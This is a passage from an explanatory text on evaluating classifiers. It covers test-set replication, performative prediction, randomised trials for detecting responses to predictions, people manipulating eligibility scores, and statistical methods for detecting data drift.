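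The difference seems to come from how the workers selected images. For each photograph, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They drew three test sets from the same pool of photographs and removed any mislabeled images. In the set that best matched the original, the average share was 73% and accuracy fell by 11.8 points. In another, the share was 85% and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. In the set of images that workers picked most often, the share was 93% and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. This 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the more modern networks in the study.

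Around ten workers judged each new photograph, so the measured shares were noisy, and the matched set may have differed from the original in its true shares. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the shares again and corrected for statistical bias in the matching. This left only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. The models may be less fragile than the first result suggested, but the correction confirms that a test score depends heavily on small decisions about which cases to include.

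In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt describe another replication of ImageNet, which selected images from the web using only their captions. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on it. Shirali and Hardt argue that people who look at images while choosing them favour stereotypical examples, and that selecting by caption reduces this bias. A lender's new test set has a similar bias if it contains only applicants whom the staff approved.

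A fresh test set can reveal overfitting to the old test cases, recent changes in the population, and peculiarities in how the original data were collected, though it may be hard to tell which of these caused a drop in performance. But the fresh set also comes from a population that has never encountered the new model.

### Why the ranking of models often survives

Although the scores fell, Recht and colleagues found that the order of the models changed little. The first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet, an early neural network, was 64th on both lists. This gives some support for testing on a fixed distribution, since the test may give the wrong error rate and still identify the better model, which is often what a deployer most needs to know.

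Miller collected new questions for SQuAD, a test in which models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. He found no sign of overfitting on the new Wikipedia questions, even though the original test had been reused for years. Scores fell sharply on text from other sources, but the models often kept the same ranking. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar result from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, where the public leaderboard predicted the ranking on private test data remarkably well, even with thousands of teams competing.

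Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested a much larger change. They used noisy web images and captions, without human labellers, to build a dataset the size of ImageNet with entirely different classes. They then trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order. This suggests that a deployer can use a public benchmark to choose an architecture and then train it on its own data. Because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every model, the result doesn't show that a model trained elsewhere will work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise concludes that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about error rates.

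Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why rankings might persist, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each classifier j has a skill s_j, and each case has a difficulty. In a given test set, the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty in the way they assume, the accuracy of classifier j is

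Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A harder test set has a higher μ, and every classifier's accuracy falls. But the classifier with the greater skill has the greater accuracy for any values of μ and σ, so the order never changes.

A single number can't represent the skill of a classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, because the shortcut helps on ordinary photographs and hurts on photographs of cows at the beach. Recent work suggests that the usual benchmarks understate this problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used shifted test sets for subsets that break the usual pattern, in which models that are more accurate on the original distribution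 are also more accurate under the shift. They found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, where the pattern reversed. Averaging over the whole set had hidden them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that rankings seem stable because the benchmarks leave out the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. A deployer who wants to rely on a ranking should therefore check it separately within the groups that matter.

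### What a silent trial leaves out

The test closest to deployment is a silent trial. The deployer runs the new model on live cases and logs its predictions, but keeps making decisions by the old procedure. Once the outcomes arrive, the deployer compares them with the log. Because the cases are as recent as possible and come through the systems that the model will later depend on, a silent trial can reveal an exogenous shift since the last records, as well as practical faults, such as a blood test whose result arrives after the doctor has to decide. It doesn't solve the selective labels problem, because a lender, for example, still observes repayment only for applicants approved under the old rule.

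Keeping the predictions secret makes the trial safe, but it also prevents people from responding to the model. The new model doesn't change what borrowers pay, applicants can't adjust to a rule that isn't in force, and nobody leaves because of the model's mistakes. The lender's forecast of 6% would prove exactly right in a silent trial because the flat rate stays in place, and the rise to 8.4% would come only with the new prices.

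The distribution map makes it possible to state this limit exactly. Perdomo and colleagues define the decoupled performative risk as the average loss of one model on the distribution that another produces:

DPR(θ_old, θ_new) = average of loss(z; θ_new) over cases z drawn from D(θ_old).

A silent trial estimates this quantity. So does every other test in this section, apart from the differences in time, place or collection that it introduces. If the records date from before any model, D(θ_old) is the population without one, and if they span several models, it is a mixture. What the deployer wants to know is the performative risk, PR(θ_new). The two are related by

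PR(θ_new) = DPR(θ_old, θ_new) + [PR(θ_new) − DPR(θ_old, θ_new)].

The term in brackets is the effect of switching from the old model's population to the new model's. A sample from D(θ_old), however large, contains no cases from D(θ_new), so passing the test is no evidence that the term is small.

There can be other reasons to think the term is small. It is zero if the population doesn't respond to the model, as when a classifier sorts photographs of galaxies. It is likely to be small if the new model makes nearly the same decisions as the old one and people respond gradually to changes. The log of a silent trial helps here because it shows how many decisions would change. A lender that finds it would treat 2% of applicants differently has less reason to worry than one that finds it would treat 40% differently. But the log only measures changes in the lender's own decisions, and a small change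 in a rule can still matter if many people can exploit it.

### When each model provokes its own response

When people respond to a classifier, tests before deployment may rank models wrongly as well as misstate their error rates. The evidence for stable rankings is little reason to trust the ranking in this setting, because most of it comes from photographs and reading questions, which don't change when a new classifier is deployed. Those experiments also tested all the models on the same new test set, whereas in deployment each model faces the distribution it produces.

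If the model of skill and difficulty is extended so that difficulty depends on which classifier is deployed, the classifier that does better in tests can do worse in use. Suppose that classifier A has a skill of 1.5 and classifier B has a skill of 1.2, and that every case in a test set is equally hard, so that σ² = 0. At a difficulty of 0, A is right 93% of the time and B 88%. If a harder test set raises the difficulty to 1 for both, they score 69% and 58%, and A is still ahead. But suppose A relies on features that applicants can easily change and B doesn't, so that deploying A raises the difficulty to 1 while deploying B raises it only to 0.4. A's accuracy in use is then 69% and B's is 79%.

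With equal variances, A stays ahead only if its advantage in skill is greater than the extra difficulty it provokes:

s_A − s_B > μ_A − μ_B.

A fixed test set can give information about the left side of this inequality but not the right. The ranking is therefore most trustworthy when people would respond to the candidates similarly, for example because the candidates use the same features in similar ways, or when one candidate is far more accurate than the other. It is least trustworthy when the more accurate candidate is only slightly better and gets that advantage from a feature that people can easily change.

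Deployment can also reverse which of the lender's forecasts is more accurate. In the silent trial, a forecast of 6% is exactly right and a forecast of 10% is wrong by four points. When the forecast sets the price of loans, a forecast of 6% leads to a default rate of 8.4% and is wrong by 2.4 points. A forecast of 10% leads to a default rate of 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 10% and is exactly right, although more borrowers default. To find this out from data, the lender would have to charge some borrowers the prices that each forecast implies, preferably choosing those borrowers at random.

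## Measuring how strongly a population responds

The simplest way for the lender to measure the response to its new prices is to compare default rates before and after it introduced them. The rate rose from 6% to 8.4%, but the two figures come from different years as well as different prices. Write r₀ for the default rate in the first year and r₁ for the rate in the second, with the pricing rule in brackets. Then

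r₁(new) − r₀(old) = [r₁(new) − r₁(old)] + [r₁(old) − r₀(old)].

The difference r₁(new) − r₁(old) is the response, and r₁(old) − r₀(old) is the exogenous shift. The lender can calculate only their sum from its records, because nobody paid the old flat rate in the second year. Suppose the lender had kept a randomly chosen half of its borrowers on the flat rate. If 6% of that half had defaulted in the second year, the new prices would account for the whole 2.4-point rise. If 7.5% had defaulted, the new prices would account for only 0.9 points.

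Comparing flagged and unflagged people within the same year removes the difference in timing but introduces a larger one. Heavy users of credit defaulted at 18% and light users at 3% before anyone acted on the flag, so this comparison would show an apparent 15-point effect even if the lender never used the classifier. As Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Actions Have Consequences*, fitting a classifier aims to make the two groups it forms as different as possible. Assigning predictions at random breaks the link between features and prediction, so both groups have the same mix of features on average, including unrecorded ones. They also experience the same economy. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions are the cause.

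### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl turn this idea into a procedure called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). It detects outcome performativity, in which a prediction about a person changes that person's outcome. Each case receives a random prediction of 0 or 1, with equal probability. Staff act on the prediction as they would on a real one and record the outcome. A chi-squared test then compares the outcomes of the two groups. At the usual 5% threshold, the test finds an effect in about 5% of trials where there is none. OPAB doesn't require a trained model, so a deployer can use it while collecting the data to train one.

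How many cases the test needs depends on the size of the effect. Let a₀ and a₁ be the chance of the outcome after a prediction of 0 and of 1, and let N be the number of cases in each group. If every count comes out exactly at its average, the chi-squared statistic is

χ² = 2N(a₀ − a₁)² / [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²].

The test reports an effect when the statistic exceeds 3.841. Setting χ² to this value and solving for N gives

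N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²].

Suppose 10% of borrowers default after a prediction that they will repay, and 13% after a prediction that they will default. The two rates add up to 0.23, so the top of the fraction is 0.46 − 0.0529 = 0.4071. The bottom is 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, and N comes to about 870. If the second rate is 11% instead of 13%, the effect is one third the size and N is about 7,200, or about eight times as many cases.

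A deployer who runs a trial with N cases will miss the effect about half the time, although Gower-Winter and Krempl describe N as the minimum number needed to detect it reliably. With N cases, the statistic just reaches the threshold when the counts are average, and chance is about as likely to push it below as above. An 80% chance of detection, a common standard for trials, requires about twice as many cases.

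| Outcome rates in the two groups | Cases per group for an even chance of detection | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 13% | 870 | 1,770 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,200 | 14,750 |
| 6% and 8.4% (the lender's old and new prices) | 890 | 1,820 |

The formula also shows which effects a trial of a given size is likely to miss. With 1,000 cases in each group, the lender has an even chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12.8%, and a worse chance of detecting a smaller rise. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given number of cases. A trial that detects nothing is therefore compatible with any effect in that region. Reporting the range of effects that the data don't exclude is more informative than reporting that there was no response.

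### How OPAB performs in tests

Most of the evidence for OPAB comes from simulations. Gower-Winter and Krempl took six public datasets, on subjects such as income, loan approvals and breast cancer, and simulated how people would respond to predictions. In one version, the prediction moves a person towards or away from the boundary of a linear classifier. In another, only a wrong prediction can change the outcome, as when a patient who would have survived gets palliative care. They used 10% of each dataset and repeated each test 100 times. Detection improved with more cases and stronger responses, much as their formulas predicted, but was harder when one outcome was far more common than the other.

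They also tested an earlier method, which compares the share of actual positives that a model catches after deployment with the share it caught on historical data. It detected responses less consistently than OPAB, and it used all of two large datasets where OPAB used a tenth. This result is tentative because they had to rebuild the method from a written description. But the method is a before-and-after comparison, so an exogenous shift can also trigger a detection.

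The one test on real responses used data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some of its recommended items at random positions on the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated the left and right positions as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. Position made a detectable difference in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes to see how often OPAB would have reached the same answer with less data. In the men's data, it detected the effect in 9% of samples of 10,000 cases and in 52% of samples of 100,000. The tiny effect and the rarity of clicks both made detection harder.

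In the women's data, OPAB reported an effect in at most 4.2% of the samples. Gower-Winter and Krempl interpret this as its false-alarm rate, and it is about what a 5% threshold should produce. However, their interpretation assumes that position has no effect on women's clicks, which a p-value of 0.87 can't establish. A position on a page is also an action rather than a prediction, so this case is a better test of the statistics than of how people respond to being classified.

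OPAB can miss a response if the prediction has opposite effects on different people. Suppose a prediction of default leads the lender to phone the borrower with budgeting advice. The call lowers the default rate of heavy users from 18% to 14%, but it annoys light users, whose rate rises from 3% to 4%. Heavy users are 20% of borrowers, so the overall rate is 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 4% = 6%, the same as without the calls. The lender can find such effects by running the test on each group separately, provided each group has enough cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that OPAB can show that a setting is performative, but can't show that it isn't unless the effect is assumed to be uniform.

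Randomizing predictions also measures only how people respond to their own prediction. An applicant who pays down a credit card before applying is responding to the rule as a whole, and this changes the mix of applicants the lender sees rather than what happens to them afterwards. Detecting that kind of response requires measuring the applicants' features.

### Alternating predictions across the feature space

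Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a method called CheckerBoard detection in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. It divides the range of a feature into blocks and gives neighbouring blocks opposite predictions, like the colours on a checkerboard. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the predictions. A response to the predictions should change direction at each swap, but there is no reason to expect this of an exogenous shift.

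For example, the lender might run two trials of 1,000 applicants each. In the first, it approves everyone in the lower half of the range of credit use and rejects everyone in the upper half. In the second, it does the reverse. Suppose that approving a half attracts similar applicants and raises its share of applications by 5 percentage points over a trial, and that rejecting it lowers its share by 5 points. Suppose also that an outside trend adds 2 points to the lower half's share in every trial. The lower half's share then rises by 7 points when the lender approves it and falls by 3 when the lender rejects it. Half the difference between these changes is the response, 5 points, and half their sum is the trend, 2 points.

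CheckerBoard detection tests for a difference of this kind without estimating its size. In each trial, it compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and records how the density of cases (how common they are in a region) changed where predictions were correct and where they were wrong. After all the trials, a statistical test compares the two sets of changes at a 1% threshold.

Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset with a confirmed response to a classifier, so they wrote a program to generate one. It draws cases from 200 clusters along a single feature. Whenever a case receives a particular prediction, the weight of its cluster goes up by a fixed amount, σ, so similar cases become more common. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run. Longer trials made detection more likely because the response had more time to build up.

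They also tested a self-defeating response, in which the weight goes down. The method detected it in every run when σ was 0.01, in half of the runs when σ was 0.001 and in 4% when σ was 0.0001. But it also reported a response in 10% of runs where σ was 0, so at the weakest setting a reported response was not evidence of a real one. False alarm rates across all the experiments ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but a test with a 1% threshold should raise a false alarm about 1% of the time for each class. An alarm from this method therefore gives a deployer reason to run a more careful trial, but is not enough to establish that the population is responding.

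The method did better on two real datasets with added responses, one on water quality and one on loans, where it was nearly perfect at all but the weakest setting. It detected nothing at any strength on a third dataset, of credit card transactions, only 0.172% of which belonged to the rarer class. This is a serious limitation because fraud is rare and is one of the clearest cases of people adapting to a classifier.

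Simulated exogenous shifts rarely caused false alarms, but sudden shifts hid the response when they came more often than the swaps. A gradual shift can also look like a response if a cluster of cases drifts from one block to the next within a trial, because the drift changes the density.

In another experiment, Gower-Winter and colleagues sent some of the cases to an ordinary classifier that caused its own response in the population. The population soon settled into a new state under that classifier, and its distribution then stayed constant, leaving no change to detect. A deployer should therefore measure the response before or during a launch, because a population that has finished responding can look just like one that never responded. Ordinary drift detectors also miss a response that has already finished, and when they do detect a change, they can't show whether the classifier caused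 it.

### Whether random predictions are acceptable

Both methods require a deployer to treat some people according to predictions that it has no reason to believe. For a lender, this means charging people random interest rates, and for a hospital, it could mean giving palliative care to a patient who might recover. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang study what can be learned without such trials. They mention concerns about users' welfare and firms' interest in offering a useful service, and add that regulation currently keeps lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

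One argument for trials is that launching a classifier without one exposes far more people to the same possible harm, with no comparison group to measure it. Suppose being predicted to default raises a borrower's chance of default from 10% to 13%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this exposes 1,770 people to the prediction and causes about 53 extra defaults. If the lender skipped the trial and the classifier predicted default for 100,000 such people, it would cause 3,000 extra defaults.

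This argument is weaker for small effects. If the prediction raises the chance of default only to 11%, the trial needs 14,750 people in each group and causes about 148 extra defaults. Halving the effect halves the harm per person but roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so trials that look for smaller effects do more harm in total. A lender can limit the harm by deciding in advance the smallest effect that would change its plans and making the trial only large enough to detect it. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that in fields where the effects are subtle and trials are costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model unless another method can detect the effects.

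A deployer can also randomise less. It can add a little noise to each score, so that only people near the cut-off could get either decision, or it can leave the predictions alone and randomise some of the decisions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that records with small random variation support conclusions only about new models whose predictions stay within that variation. If the lender adds two points of noise to its forecasts, it can learn what would happen if it changed them by one point, but not by ten.

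### What existing records can reveal

Suppose a trial is out of the question. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when a deployer could estimate the response from ordinary records. They assume that predictions affect outcomes but not features, and define the quantity to estimate as

M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for people with features x if they receive the prediction ŷ.

Here ŷ can be any prediction, not just the current model's. A deployer who knows M can work out what would happen under any new model by setting ŷ to that model's predictions.

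Ignoring M has a measurable cost. If the outcome changes by α for each unit of change in the prediction, a model that fits the old records perfectly has an extra squared error under the new predictions of

α² × average of (new prediction − old prediction)².

The lender's α is 0.4, so if the new predictions differ from the old ones by 10 points for everyone, the old model is off by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points.

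Estimating M requires a record of the predictions, which many deployers don't keep. Even complete records may not be enough, because most models always give the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose a person's outcome is y = ax + bŷ, where a is the direct effect of the feature x and b is the effect of the prediction, and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x. The records then follow the line y = (a + b)x. If the slope is 0.5, b could be 0.2 and a 0.3, or b could be 0 and a 0.5. More data would give a more precise estimate of the slope but wouldn't help distinguish these two cases.

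If the model had instead predicted ŷ = x + x², the records would follow y = (a + b)x + bx². Any curvature would then come from the prediction, and its size would give b. This works only because the example assumes that the direct effect of the features is linear. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version in which the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. They find this plausible for modern machine learning models, which often have far more parameters than the task requires. However, the deployer has to assume that the direct relation is simple, since it can't be confirmed from the same records.

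Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off is more credible. If the lender approves everyone with a score of 600 or more, applicants who score 599 and 601 are almost identical but receive different decisions. Any jump in their outcomes at 600 is evidence of the decision's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It measures the effect near the cut-off, and applying the result to people far from it requires assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. The design fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they are on.

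Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census data with simulated responses. They trained a model on people's features and the predictions they had received, then tested it on the population that a different predictor would produce. The method worked when the original predictions had some randomness, came from a sufficiently complex model, or took only a few values. Otherwise, including the predictions as a feature gave worse results than leaving them out. They advise using such estimates for small changes to a model, made step by step, because conclusions about very different models depend more on the assumptions.

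### A large response: the order of search results

The clearest field measurement of a response comes from web search. A search engine ranks pages by their predicted usefulness, and the ranking affects which ones people click. To measure this effect, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024, *An engine not a camera*) built a browser extension that rearranges search results before the user sees them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the first three results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for users to notice. Repeating a search gave the same arrangement, so users couldn't see two versions of a page.

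The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants. The analysis excluded each participant's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew about the study, and clicks that the extension couldn't classify. This left 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google. The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second. Moving it to third place reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so Google's click data would have seemed to confirm almost any of these rankings. But quality did matter to some extent, since Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did there.

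Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these figures to estimate performative power, a measure of how far a firm can move its users by changing what its algorithm does. To define it, take a set of changes that the firm could make. For each one, find how much the outcome of each user would differ from the outcome under the current algorithm, ignoring whether it goes up or down, and average over the users. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

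PP = maximum over changes a of the average over users q of E|z_current(q) − z_a(q)|.

Here z(q) is the outcome for user q, and E is the average over any randomness in that outcome. In the search experiment, each search takes the place of a user, and z is 1 if the person clicks the result that Google ranked first and 0 otherwise.

The fall from 43% to 24% shows that Google's performative power in this sense is at least 0.19, and the move to third place raises the minimum to 0.27. The true value could be higher because the firm could make larger changes than these, and because opposite responses cancel out in the click rate. If a swap makes some people click a result and others stop clicking it, both groups add to performative power, but the click rate may be unchanged. The measure also depends on the outcome and the set of changes, so one firm can have a lot of power over clicks and little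 over purchases.

The experiment was motivated by a European Commission case. In 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service by moving rival services down its results and placing its own in eye-catching boxes. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, the combination of ads, boxes and a one-place demotion reduced clicks on the first result by 66%. The demotion alone, or the ads and boxes alone, had a smaller effect.

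The sample of 85 people, whom the researchers recruited personally, is not representative, but the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom. The experiment also measured only what people do when they see a single altered page, assuming that the page didn't affect their later searches. It therefore couldn't detect longer-term responses to a permanent change in Google's rankings, when users might learn to scroll further and websites would adapt to the new rules.

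### A weak response: dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used a system that predicted which students were at risk of not finishing school. Twice a year, schools received a list of students labeled green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023). The state hoped that schools would help the students with the worst labels, which would have made the predictions self-defeating.

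Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used nearly a decade of data to evaluate Wisconsin's system for predicting which students will drop out. The system sorted students accurately by risk and may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. The classifier was good but the response to it was small at best, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much a population will respond.

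One likely reason is that the predictions did not lead to effective help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did. Schools may have done nothing differently for students with a red label, in which case the label could hardly have changed the outcome, or they may have given help that didn't work. Without records, nobody can tell which happened. This matters to a state that plans to use the same predictions with a better-funded programme, because the response could become much stronger if schools had previously done nothing.

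Perdomo and colleagues argue more broadly that whether students drop out depends largely on the conditions in their schools and districts, so schools could direct help just as well without individual predictions. Their argument doesn't depend on the predictions being inaccurate or the help being ineffective.

### When people manipulate the inputs

Responses to a published rule are hard to study by randomising predictions, because the rule applies to everyone. A deployer can sometimes identify such a response from the shape of the score distribution, as with Colombia's poverty score. In the 1990s, the government began interviewing poor households and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, using a fixed formula based on housing, utilities, education and family members. Urban families with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits.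 The formula worked like a classifier with a cut-off, although it wasn't a machine learning model.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Local officials learned the formula for the eligibility score some time after July 1997. From then on, families' scores were concentrated at or below the cut-off of 47, and the number of families dropped sharply right above it. A recession would make many families poorer, but it wouldn't produce a sharp drop exactly at the cut-off. Camacho and Conover also calculated the score for families in three national household surveys, where nobody could gain from a low score, and found no such drop at 47.

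They also looked for places where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% had their interviews after 1997. The recorded scores mostly matched the answers, so whoever was responsible had usually changed the answers, not just the scores. Families could have lied or hidden their possessions, but newspaper reports and patterns in the data suggest that local politicians were also involved, in exchange for votes. A deployer that looks only for gaming by applicants may miss manipulation by the people who collect its data.

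The jump was larger where elections for mayor were close, and seemed smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. This fits the cost–benefit model of strategic classification, if the risk of getting caught counts as a cost. A regression discontinuity study of the insurance would be invalid if it ignored the jump, because the families just below 47 include many whom someone placed there on purpose.

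In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) used a large field experiment in Kenya to study how hard it is for people to change each kind of behavior that a decision rule uses. They modelled this difficulty and designed rules that allow for it. Their rules did better than rules from ordinary supervised learning, even when people knew exactly how the decision worked. This is indirect evidence that manipulation was substantial, because a rule that ignores manipulation would have done no worse if people had left their behavior unchanged.

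### What makes a response strong or weak

The same kind of action can produce responses of very different sizes. Google and the fashion shop both changed where an item appeared on a page. Moving the first search result down one place reduced its clicks by 44%, but the difference between left and right in the shop was so small that even 100,000 cases were enough to detect it only about half the time. This is probably because people read search results from the top and stop early, but can take in a row of clothes at a glance. The effect of position in search was also larger when there were more results to choose from, as one would expect if people rely on the ranking to avoid reading them all.

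When a response works through a decision, it helps to check how reliably the prediction leads to an action that affects the outcome. In web search, the ranking is itself the action, so every prediction reaches the user. In Wisconsin, by contrast, each school decided what a label meant. The strength of the response also depends on the firm's market position. A lender that raises its prices in a competitive market may lose customers to other lenders instead of causing defaults, while a lender with no competitors can cause many defaults.

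Manipulation depends on whether people know the rule, what they gain by satisfying it and how easily they can do so. These conditions can change while the classifier stays the same. A study of Colombia's score in 1996 would have found no jump at 47, because few people outside the central government knew the formula. The response appeared when the formula became more widely known, although the score and the cut-off had not changed.

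## Detecting that the incoming data have changed

A response can begin years after a rule comes into use, as it did with Colombia's poverty score, so a deployer that measured the response at launch still needs to monitor the incoming data. The lender can monitor the features of new applicants, the scores its classifier gives them, and the classifier's errors. Features and scores are available at once. Errors show directly whether the classifier has got worse, but they require labels (recorded outcomes), and a borrower may not default until months after getting the loan. Engineers often use changes in the features as a substitute, but these correlate only weakly with losses of performance, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

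The lender also has to choose between comparing two fixed samples, such as last year's applicants and this month's, and checking for a change after each new applicant.

### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test calculates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as the observed ones do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single numerical feature. For each value, it finds the share of cases at or below that value in each sample, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 80% of a lender's applicants last year used at most a third of their available credit, compared with 60% this month, and that is the largest gap, the statistic is 0.2. With 100 applicants in each sample, the threshold at the 5% level is about 0.19, so the test narrowly raises an alarm. With a million in each, the threshold is about 0.002, and the lender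 gets alarms about differences too small to matter.

An image has thousands of features, one or more for each pixel, and testing them all is inefficient. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of first reducing each image to a few numbers. Their basic procedure has three steps:

1. Apply the same reduction to held-out images from the old data and to the new images.
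2. Run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the resulting numbers.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of tests.

"Failing Loudly" compares ways of detecting shift in handwritten digits and small photographs, altered by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of a class. Most of the methods first reduce each image to fewer numbers, and the best reduction was to use the scores that an ordinary classifier gives to each class. Averaged over all the alterations, tests on these scores detected the shift 47% of the time with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. Tests on raw pixels detected it 36% and 72% of the time. The size of the shift mattered more than the method. With 100 images, tests on the scores detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

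Deployers already have the classifier's scores, so a lender with fifty features can run one test on the scores instead of one on each feature. The test will miss any change in the features that leaves the distribution of scores the same.

### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

A large shift doesn't always reduce a classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one range of angles, then gave it photographs taken from the opposite side. The tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this difference didn't affect accuracy.

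*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a similar case in medicine, where tissue images from two outside sites both differed greatly from those at the model's own site, but the model classified tumours substantially worse at only one of them. A different scanner or stain changes how an image looks, but a test for input shift can't determine whether the model depends on what changed.

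The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a change in bankruptcy law makes default more attractive, and the default rate of light users of credit rises from 3% to 12%, while heavy users still default at 18%. The error rate of the lender's rule, which flags only heavy users, rises from 18.8% to 26%. If a missed default is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, the lender should now flag light users too, because 12% is above the threshold of one eleventh. But the distributions of every feature and of the scores are unchanged, so tests on them will raise alarms no more often than they would by chance.

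### How often a monitor raises false alarms

Suppose the lender tests fifty features every week at the 5% level and nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance that none raises an alarm is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so the lender gets at least one false alarm in about 92% of weeks. Correlation between features usually lowers this rate, but staff may still learn to ignore the alarms.

The usual way to limit false alarms across many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 50 features and a permitted rate of 5% per week, each feature is tested at the 0.1% level, and false alarms occur in about 5% of weeks. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 93%. Keeping that chance to 5% for the whole year requires dividing by all 2,600 tests.

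Each correction makes real changes harder to detect. The table shows this effect on a test for a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of heavy users.

| The 5% error rate covers | Level of each test | Chance of detection with 1,000 cases per sample | Cases per sample for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 76% | 1,100 |
| Fifty features in one week | 0.1% | 27% | 2,400 |
| Fifty features every week for a year | 0.002% | under 6% | 3,600 |

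Repeatedly testing the same growing sample causes false alarms too. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated draws from an unchanging bell curve and tested the average after the 20th draw and after each further draw up to the 100th. Each test used the 5% level, but 23% of the simulations produced at least one false alarm. That rate is far below the 98% that 81 independent tests would give, because the tests share most of their data. A correction that ignores this overlap is therefore too strict and needlessly loses power.

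### Watching a stream

Methods designed for streams take repeated checking into account. A widely used one is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. It monitors a series of numbers between 0 and 1, typically 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction, and keeps a window of recent cases. After each new case, it does the following:

1. It adds the case to the window.
2. It considers the ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the average of the two parts.
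3. If the averages at any cut differ by more than a threshold, it reports a change and drops the oldest cases until no cut exceeds the threshold.

In its simplest version, the threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With n₀ cases in the older part, n₁ in the newer part and n in total, it is

√[ ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) ],

where δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. If δ is 5% and each part has 1,000 cases, the error rate has to change by about 11 percentage points. With 10,000 cases in each part, 3.8 points are enough. The window grows while conditions are stable, which makes ADWIN more sensitive, and shrinks after a change, so that old cases don't distort the new average.

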